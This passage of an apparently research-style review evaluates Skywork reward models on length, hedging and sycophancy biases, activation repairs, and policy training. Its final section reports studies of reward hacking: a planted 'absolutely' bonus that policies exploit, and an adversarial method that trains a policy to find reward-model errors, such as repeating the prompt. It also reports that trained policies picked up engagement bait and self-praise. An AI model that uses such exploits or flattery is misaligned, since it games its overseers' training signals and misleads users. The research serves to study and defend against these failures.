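3. The same language model rewrites the correct solution to be much more verbose without changing its answer. The result averages 477 words.
4. The reward model scores all three, and the researchers count how often each correct version outscores the incorrect solution.

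| Model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect | Verbose, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2 Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| V2 Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| V2 Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Ai2 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The DeBERTa model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones here, but it shows the familiar bias of scoring long answers higher. The newer models have the opposite bias. For V2 Qwen 8B, padding a correct solution raises the rate at which a shorter, wrong solution outscores it from 15% to 29%. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated their data against verbosity. A reward model can reasonably mark down padding, but not so much that a wrong answer wins. Some of the drop in score may be deserved, though, because an 8B language model can introduce mistakes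 when it stretches its own solution to almost three times the length.

V2 Llama 8B has the smallest penalty of the four newer models, at 7.5 points. It is also the least accurate of them on the concise solutions, despite its lead on the benchmarks.

### Removing a bias from the activations

The repair in the last column changes the score without retraining the model. Just before its final layer, a reward model represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the activation vector $h$. The final layer multiplies $h$ by fixed weights $w$ and may add a constant: $r = w \cdot h + b$. The researchers average $h$ over many verbose correct answers, subtract the average over the matching concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then remove that direction from every response's activations:

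$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The term $p \cdot h$ measures how strongly a response points in the verbose direction, and $w \cdot p$ measures how much the score depends on that direction. If $w \cdot p$ is negative, the original score penalized verbose responses, and the correction removes that penalty.

The length repair works well for the two Qwen models, with almost no loss on concise answers. V2 Llama 8B's improvement of 2.1 points is not statistically significant. No Skywork model lost more than about a point on RewardBench 2 after the repair. The paper's starting scores on that benchmark are five to nine points above the official ones, so only the before-and-after comparison is useful.

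Work on V1 shows why it is important to test such a repair directly. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a toolkit for tracing a reward model's score through its layers and applies it to the V1 8B model (v0.2) and ArmoRM, on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. In the Skywork model, the score difference between two responses reaches half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Nadaf also estimated how much each component contributed to the score, then swapped components' activations between the two responses to measure their actual effect. The two rankings of components did not match (their average correlation was −0.26), so a component with a large estimated contribution may have little effect on the score.

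The toolkit includes paired examples for length, confidence, formatting, sycophancy and repetition. Nadaf calls these small default sets "diagnostic, not statistical", so they cannot confirm or rule out the V2 findings on length.

### Why longer responses can still have higher scores

On RewardBench 2, all three Skywork models' scores tend to rise with response length. The rank correlation is 0.27 for V2 Llama 8B, 0.30 for V2 Qwen 8B and 0.47 for V2 Qwen 0.6B. These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they may not contradict the penalty on length.

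A correlation between length and score pooled across prompts is a poor guide to which of two answers to the same prompt will score higher. Suppose one prompt asks for a fact and gets answers of 20 and 40 words, with scores of 2 and 1. Another asks for an essay and gets answers of 400 and 800 words, with scores of 10 and 9. The shorter answer scores higher both times, but the rank correlation between length and score across all four answers is +0.6, because the essay prompt has longer answers and higher scores.

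Fein and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between length and score within each prompt, using 64 responses from a small Llama model. For the Skywork models, it ranged from +0.07 to +0.13 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and from −0.02 to +0.02 on GSM8K. So when the length of a language model's answers varies naturally, it hardly affects how Skywork's models rank them. The large penalty appears when someone pads an answer on purpose. It may not apply to RM-Bench's longer versions because they add detail as well as words.

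The repair therefore made little difference to best-of-64 selection on GSM8K. Average accuracy across the five models rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model. No Skywork model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points.

### Hedged answers and agreement with the user

The penalty for expressing doubt is larger and more consistent. Fein and colleagues took questions from four datasets and compared "The answer is X" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A correct answer should score higher than an incorrect one with or without the hedge, and an incorrect answer should score higher when hedged than when stated confidently.

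| Measure | V2 Qwen 0.6B | V2 Qwen 8B | V2 Llama 8B | Five-model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | 30.6 | 23.1 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Sides with the user's wrong answer | 43% | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| Sides with the user's right answer | 84% | 96% | 89% | 86% |

V2 Llama 8B, the benchmark leader, scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one more than half the time on three of the four datasets. On the multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the hedged correct answer scored higher only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, the hedged one scored higher at most 10% of the time on any dataset. Training on these scores would reward a chatbot for sounding sure whether or not it was right. The study tests only one hedging phrase, but the effect is too large to dismiss.

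Removing a "hedging" direction cut V2 Llama 8B's average penalty from 27.1 points to 0.8. Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added the label "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked how well the highest-scoring label matched the answer's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for V2 Qwen 8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for V2 Llama 8B. Removing them at half strength left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

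The sycophancy test adds a line to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is X". The percentages in the table cover only questions whose answers the reward model ranked correctly without that line. Skywork's models do better than the five-model average, but when the user is wrong, V2 Llama 8B still scores the user's answer higher 31% of the time.

Some of that 31% may have causes other than deference. When the user suggests the *right* answer, V2 Llama 8B picks it 89% of the time, down from 100% on the same questions without the suggestion. The extra sentence alone seems to change some rankings. Deference is still the most likely reason for most of the 31%, but a control with a neutral added sentence would give a better estimate.

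The simple repair also works poorly for sycophancy. On BigBench, one of the four datasets, removing an "agreement" direction reduced the rate at which wrong suggestions misled V2 Llama 8B from 31% to 18%, but it also reduced the rate at which right suggestions corrected the model's mistakes from 36% to 16%. A single direction in the activations does not separate correct agreement with a user from incorrect agreement.

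### Answer position and familiar writing

Skywork's models score each response separately, so they cannot favour whichever of two responses comes first, as a language-model judge might. Their scores can still depend on where the correct option appears in a multiple-choice question. When Fein and colleagues listed the options in a sentence, V2 Llama 8B's accuracy differed by 24 points on GSM8K depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and by 3 points or less on the other three datasets. This is a problem for anyone using the model to grade multiple-choice maths, but the evidence does not show a general position bias.

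The evidence on writing style is harder to interpret. The researchers used ten language models to measure how typical each of 4,800 responses was of a particular model's writing. For language model $m$, they took the log-probability of the response per byte of text, $s_m$, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{k \neq m}\, s_k(y \mid x)$$

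A high value means that the text is more predictable to $m$ than to the other models. The researchers correlated this value with the reward. For V2 Llama 8B, the correlation was +0.25 when $m$ was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, +0.19 when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (the reward model's base), and −0.21 when it was the older Llama-2-7B chat model. V2 Qwen 0.6B had the strongest correlation of any Skywork model, +0.37, also with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as $m$.

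The paper treats these correlations as contamination of the reward by style. They do not show a simple preference for models related to the reward model, because V2 Qwen 0.6B's correlation with its own base model is slightly negative. The correlations could also have a harmless explanation, since text typical of a stronger language model may be better text, which a good reward model should score higher. They are also hard to interpret because, like the length correlations on RewardBench 2, they pool responses to different prompts. A clearer test would be to rewrite one answer in several models' styles without changing its content, then compare the scores.

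## What happens when a language model is optimised against the scores

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses. Training a language model against the reward model shifts its responses towards whatever scores higher, including responses that the reward model overrates. A flaw that affects one response in a thousand barely changes a benchmark result, but training can make that kind of response common.

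Even without training, choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses will score about 2.5 above average, with half of that coming from quality and half from error. Quality still improves in this simple model, but it can fall if large errors are more common than large differences in quality, or if the policy learns to produce responses that get inflated scores.

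Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, planted a flaw in the reward to see how fast a policy would exploit it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B policies with GRPO on scores from the V1 8B model (v0.2), but added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, to any response containing the word "absolutely". One policy answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. At the start, the word appeared in 3% of the direct policy's responses and 1% of the reasoning policy's. These figures rose to 19% and 96% respectively after 70 training steps, and to 95% and 96% after 100.

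### Best-of-N

Best-of-N puts less pressure on a reward model because it can only choose among responses the policy already generates. If 1% of responses contain "absolutely", the chance that at least one of 64 does is 47%, so best-of-64 cannot raise the share of responses containing the word above 47%, however large a bonus the reward model gives it.

On RMB's lists of responses, where only the top choice counts, Liu and colleagues report scores of 58.7% for the V1 8B model (v0.2), 61.5% for the V1 27B (v0.2) and 82.5% for V2 Llama 8B. Even the 0.6B V2 model scores 68.8%, above the 66.1% for GPT-4o as a judge. But these lists are fixed, so the results do not show how much a policy's answers improve.

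*Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) independently tests the V1 8B model (v0.2) on questions whose answers can be checked. The model is a baseline for SWIFT, a tiny scorer that scores answers using the policy's internal activations instead of its text. Each test has 500 questions, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers when the Skywork model chooses them.

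| Policy and test | One answer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 39.0 | 43.8 | 48.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 47.2 | 52.2 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Ministral-8B, MATH | 51.0 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 80.4 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Ministral-8B, GSM8K | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

Selection with the Skywork model helped in every case, and accuracy had not clearly begun to fall by N = 64. When Starling-7B chose among Ministral's MATH answers, by contrast, accuracy fell from 53.8% at N = 4 to 47.0% at N = 64, which is worse than taking a single answer. The Skywork model had the highest average of the six ready-made reward models on both MATH and GSM8K.

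SWIFT did better still, averaging 57.5% on MATH against Skywork's 52.9%, and 89.0% on GSM8K against 85.4%. Guo and colleagues trained it on 6,000 questions from each dataset, with eight answers per question, each marked right or wrong. For a narrow task with that much checked data, training a small scorer is probably the better choice. The comparison does not show how the two would do on requests without an answer key.

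### Training Llama and Qwen policies

The V2 paper tabulates GRPO results for two policies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The set-up comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether BLEU, an old measure of word overlap with a reference answer, could replace a reward model. *BLEUBERI* used the V1 8B model (v0.2) for comparison. The V2 paper's figures for the starting models, ordinary fine-tuning and V1 8B match those in *BLEUBERI* to the decimal on all four benchmarks, so Skywork appears to have copied those rows and run the others itself.

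The table below combines the two papers' results. Each figure is an average across MT-Bench, WildBench and two versions of Arena-Hard, all of which use a language model as judge.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Run by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.1 | 34.3 | Chang |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers, one pass | 33.2 | 40.0 | Chang |
| Fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 32.1 | 45.8 | Chang |
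| GRPO with BLEU | 32.2 | 44.6 | Chang |
| GRPO with V1 8B | 31.6 | 45.9 | Chang |
| GRPO with V1 27B | 34.4 | 49.0 | Skywork |
| GRPO with V2 Qwen 4B | 38.2 | 50.2 | Skywork |
| GRPO with V2 Llama 8B | 40.9 | 52.3 | Skywork |
| Developer's own chat version | 40.1 | 51.2 | Chang |

In the V2 paper, reinforcement learning on V1 8B's scores raised Llama's average by 2.5 points, from 29.1 to 31.6. Fine-tuning the same starting model raised it to 33.2. The lower reinforcement learning result therefore doesn't show that the training damaged the policy.

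Qwen gained 11.6 points with V1 8B. Most of that gain came from the reward itself, because Chang and colleagues found that GRPO with random rewards added only 1.0. But fine-tuning for the same number of steps worked just as well, and BLEU did almost as well. V1 8B was therefore about as useful as a set of reference answers, which still makes it valuable when no such answers exist.

The Llama result is also fragile. In another run, Chang and colleagues trained on the 5,000 prompts where the starting model's responses had the lowest V1 8B scores. Qwen reached 45.8, almost the same as before, but Llama fell to 27.8, below its starting point. The drop may be noise, since most of it came from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

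V2 Llama 8B produced the best policies in the table, slightly ahead of the developers' own chat versions. However, the gap between 31.6 and 40.9 for Llama overstates the improvement from V1 to V2, because the prompts also changed. Skywork trained on difficult prompts from its own preference data, whereas Chang and colleagues used a public instruction dataset. The V1 27B run is a fairer comparison, since Skywork presumably used the same prompts for it. V2 Llama 8B leads that run by 6.5 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen. Some of this lead could come from V2 having been trained on those prompts.

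The V2 paper's table doesn't include response lengths, repeated runs or human judgements of the policies. In a separate test, V2 Llama 8B agreed with people on 81.2% of preference pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o, but that test used fixed responses.

A user also has to decide whether the reward model and the policy should share a base model. Malik and colleagues found in their PPO experiments that results can get much worse when the two come from different model families, so the top model on a benchmark may be the wrong choice for a particular policy. This problem doesn't appear in Skywork's results, where the Llama-based V2 model raised Qwen's score by 18.0 points and Llama's by 11.8. However, Skywork used a different algorithm, and Qwen may have had more to gain.

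### Better chat scores, worse at exact instructions

Bhaskar and colleagues also used GRPO with the V1 8B model (v0.2) in their main experiments, on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. They first fine-tuned each policy on answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the table below, the chat score is the average of WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2. IFEval uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as "do not use commas". Each cell gives the score before and after reinforcement learning.

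| Policy | Chat, direct | IFEval, direct | Chat, reasoning | IFEval, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 50.5 → 36.8 | 11.5 → 35.4 | 56.0 → 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 46.6 → 38.4 | 18.8 → 34.7 | 56.4 → 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 70.8 → 61.2 | 19.4 → 44.0 | 72.3 → 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 61.6 → 63.0 | 21.1 → 39.2 | 66.4 → 60.1 |

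Chat scores rose by at least 14 points in all eight runs, while IFEval scores fell in seven. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the fall to the reward model, which they say does not reliably detect whether a response follows the kind of instructions IFEval tests. V1 8B's score of 42.5% on precise instructions in RewardBench 2 is consistent with this. But if poor detection were the only problem, IFEval scores might be expected to stay flat. A drop this large suggests that the reward model gives higher scores to something that conflicts with the instructions, perhaps longer and more heavily formatted answers.

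Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of hard maths problems, rose in all eight runs, so the damage was not general. The damage also depended on the algorithm. For the direct Llama-3.1-8B policy, DPO on pairs labelled by the same reward model left the IFEval score at 51.4, while PPO lowered it to 42.0 and GRPO to 36.8. GRPO also improved chat performance the most.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found similar side effects when it used the larger of the original V1 models (27B) to label response pairs for DPO. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generated two responses to each prompt, and only the 40% of pairs with the widest score gaps were kept for training. The trained policy did better on AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions on which its score rose from 78.1 to 82.0, but worse on FollowBench, another instruction-following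 test.

On IFEval, the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under strict scoring. Under looser scoring, which cleans up each response slightly before checking it, the share rose from 75.0% to 75.8%. Many of the new failures may therefore come from extra formatting or introductory lines.

The same paper tested checklists as a remedy. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct turned each prompt into a list of yes-or-no requirements and graded the responses on each one, with small programs checking the requirements that code can verify. DPO on the resulting pairs improved scores on all five benchmarks and kept strict IFEval at 72.6%, although the Skywork-labelled pairs still gave a much better result on AlpacaEval. Checklists are open to reward hacking too. In early runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, until the researchers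 added a requirement to address the request directly. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the 72B model grades every checklist item 25 times.

Bhaskar and colleagues also replaced V1 8B with a V2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping Llama-3.1-8B as the policy. The reasoning policy's chat score rose from 35.4 to 39.0, and its score on IFBench, a newer test of precise instructions, rose from 15.6 to 19.7. But its score on MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, fell from 61.7 to 47.7, compared with 61.1 before reinforcement learning. The direct policy's knowledge score fell less, from 59.7 to 55.6.

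This is a warning sign for V2, but V2 may not have caused the drop. The knowledge score dropped to 50.7 with V1 as the reward and a different set of prompts. Each result also appears to come from a single run. Anyone training on V2's scores should still test knowledge separately, because the chat benchmarks would not have revealed the drop.

ArmoRM did far worse as the reward in the same experiment, with chat scores of 8.8 for the direct policy and 14.8 for the reasoning one, barely above the starting scores. V1 8B worked much better as the reward, even though it learned most of its preferences from ArmoRM's labels. In the checklist paper's DPO runs, ArmoRM and V1 27B gave similar results on IFEval and InFoBench. ArmoRM's errors may do more harm when the policy can keep exploiting them than when it learns from a fixed set of pairs.

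### What the trained policies write

V1's preference for rich formatting carried over to the policies. In Chang and colleagues' runs, 91% of responses from both V1-trained policies used Markdown, compared with 48% for Qwen and 42% for Llama after one pass of fine-tuning. With BLEU as the reward, 71% of Qwen's responses and 62% of Llama's used it.

Response length is less consistent. The V1-trained Qwen policy averaged 554 tokens, compared with 947 after fine-tuning, while the Llama policy averaged 764, compared with 675. Chang and colleagues capped responses at 512 tokens during training, so very long answers could not earn extra reward. Bhaskar and colleagues allowed up to 4,096 tokens, and their Llama-3.1-8B policies' responses grew by about 170 words. Judged quality also improved, with length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores rising from 26.8 to 46.7 for the direct policy.

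Some of the other changes are harder to defend. The share of responses that end by offering more help, which Bhaskar and colleagues call engagement bait, rose by 18 percentage points for the direct policy and 23 for the reasoning policy. The share containing self-praise, such as "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 11 and 22 points respectively. The reward model may score these phrases highly, or they may accompany something else that it scores highly. Scoring the same responses with and without the phrases would show which.

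Factual accuracy improved less than the chat scores might suggest. Chang and colleagues split the Qwen policies' answers into individual claims and checked each one by web search. The V1-trained policy had the lowest share of supported claims on all three question sets:

| Question set | Fine-tuning | GRPO with BLEU | GRPO with V1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 57.2% | 63.9% | 56.0% |
| LongFact | 82.6% | 84.9% | 81.6% |
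| AskHistorians | 48.4% | 49.4% | 45.0% |

The gaps to fine-tuning are small. On FreshQA, the V1-trained policy wrote 234 tokens per answer, compared with 87 after fine-tuning, and made more than twice as many claims. It therefore gave more correct information in total, but also made more claims that the search did not support.

Human judgements of these policies are scarce. Two BLEUBERI authors compared 120 pairs of Qwen responses without knowing which policy had produced each response. They rated the BLEU-trained policy better than or tied with the V1-trained one in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases respectively.

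In a blind human ranking on 50 WildBench prompts, Bhaskar and colleagues' reasoning policy beat their direct one 62% of the time and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 60% of the time. The direct policy beat the 70B model only 40% of the time, even though language-model judges had put it ahead on all three chat benchmarks. With 50 prompts, this result could be chance, but it is a reason not to rely on those judges alone. Neither study asked people to compare a policy before and after reinforcement learning, which would be the most direct test of whether training on Skywork's scores helps.

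### Documented reward hacking

There is little direct evidence of reward hacking against a Skywork model. The drops in IFEval look like a side effect of optimising the Skywork score, but the tables that report them do not include that score. The clearest evidence is in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which attacked the original V1 27B model in two ways.

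The first attack was ordinary reinforcement learning run for too long. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 240 steps, three times the number that gave the best results, and compared its responses with the original model's. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the new response higher but a judge preferred the old one. This happened in 20% of the roughly 50 pairs shown to human judges. The rate was 32% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge and 14% with Llama 405B. Overtraining therefore led to reward hacking, but only in a minority of responses.

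The second attack trained a policy to look for the reward model's mistakes. Write $r_1$ for V1 27B's score and $r_2$ for the score from a 70B reward model made by Nvidia. The policy's reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y) \quad \text{if } r_1(x, y) > T(x)$$

and a lower value otherwise. Here $T(x)$ is the average V1 27B score of ordinary responses to the prompt, and $\lambda$ is well above 1. The policy did best with responses that Skywork's model scored above average and Nvidia's scored very low. After the researchers had filtered for the strongest disagreements, human judges confirmed every attack they checked, and both language-model judges confirmed 99%. Some of the successful responses simply repeated the prompt. The same method had success rates of 83% and 79% with human judges against two Nvidia reward models, so the weakness is not peculiar to Skywork.

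Those rates show that serious errors exist and that an 8B policy can learn to trigger them. They do not predict what happens in normal training, where the policy is not rewarded for a low score from a second model. The method also needs a second reward model that does not share the first one's flaws.

As a remedy, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to a reward model's training data as rejected responses, retrained it and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the retrained model's scores kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but the method used about three times as much compute. Using more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse.

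They tested this remedy on their own 8B reward models and did not retrain Skywork's. V2's curators also searched for the reward model's errors, but only among existing preference pairs, so a response that just repeats the prompt would have entered V2's training data only if one of the source datasets contained it.
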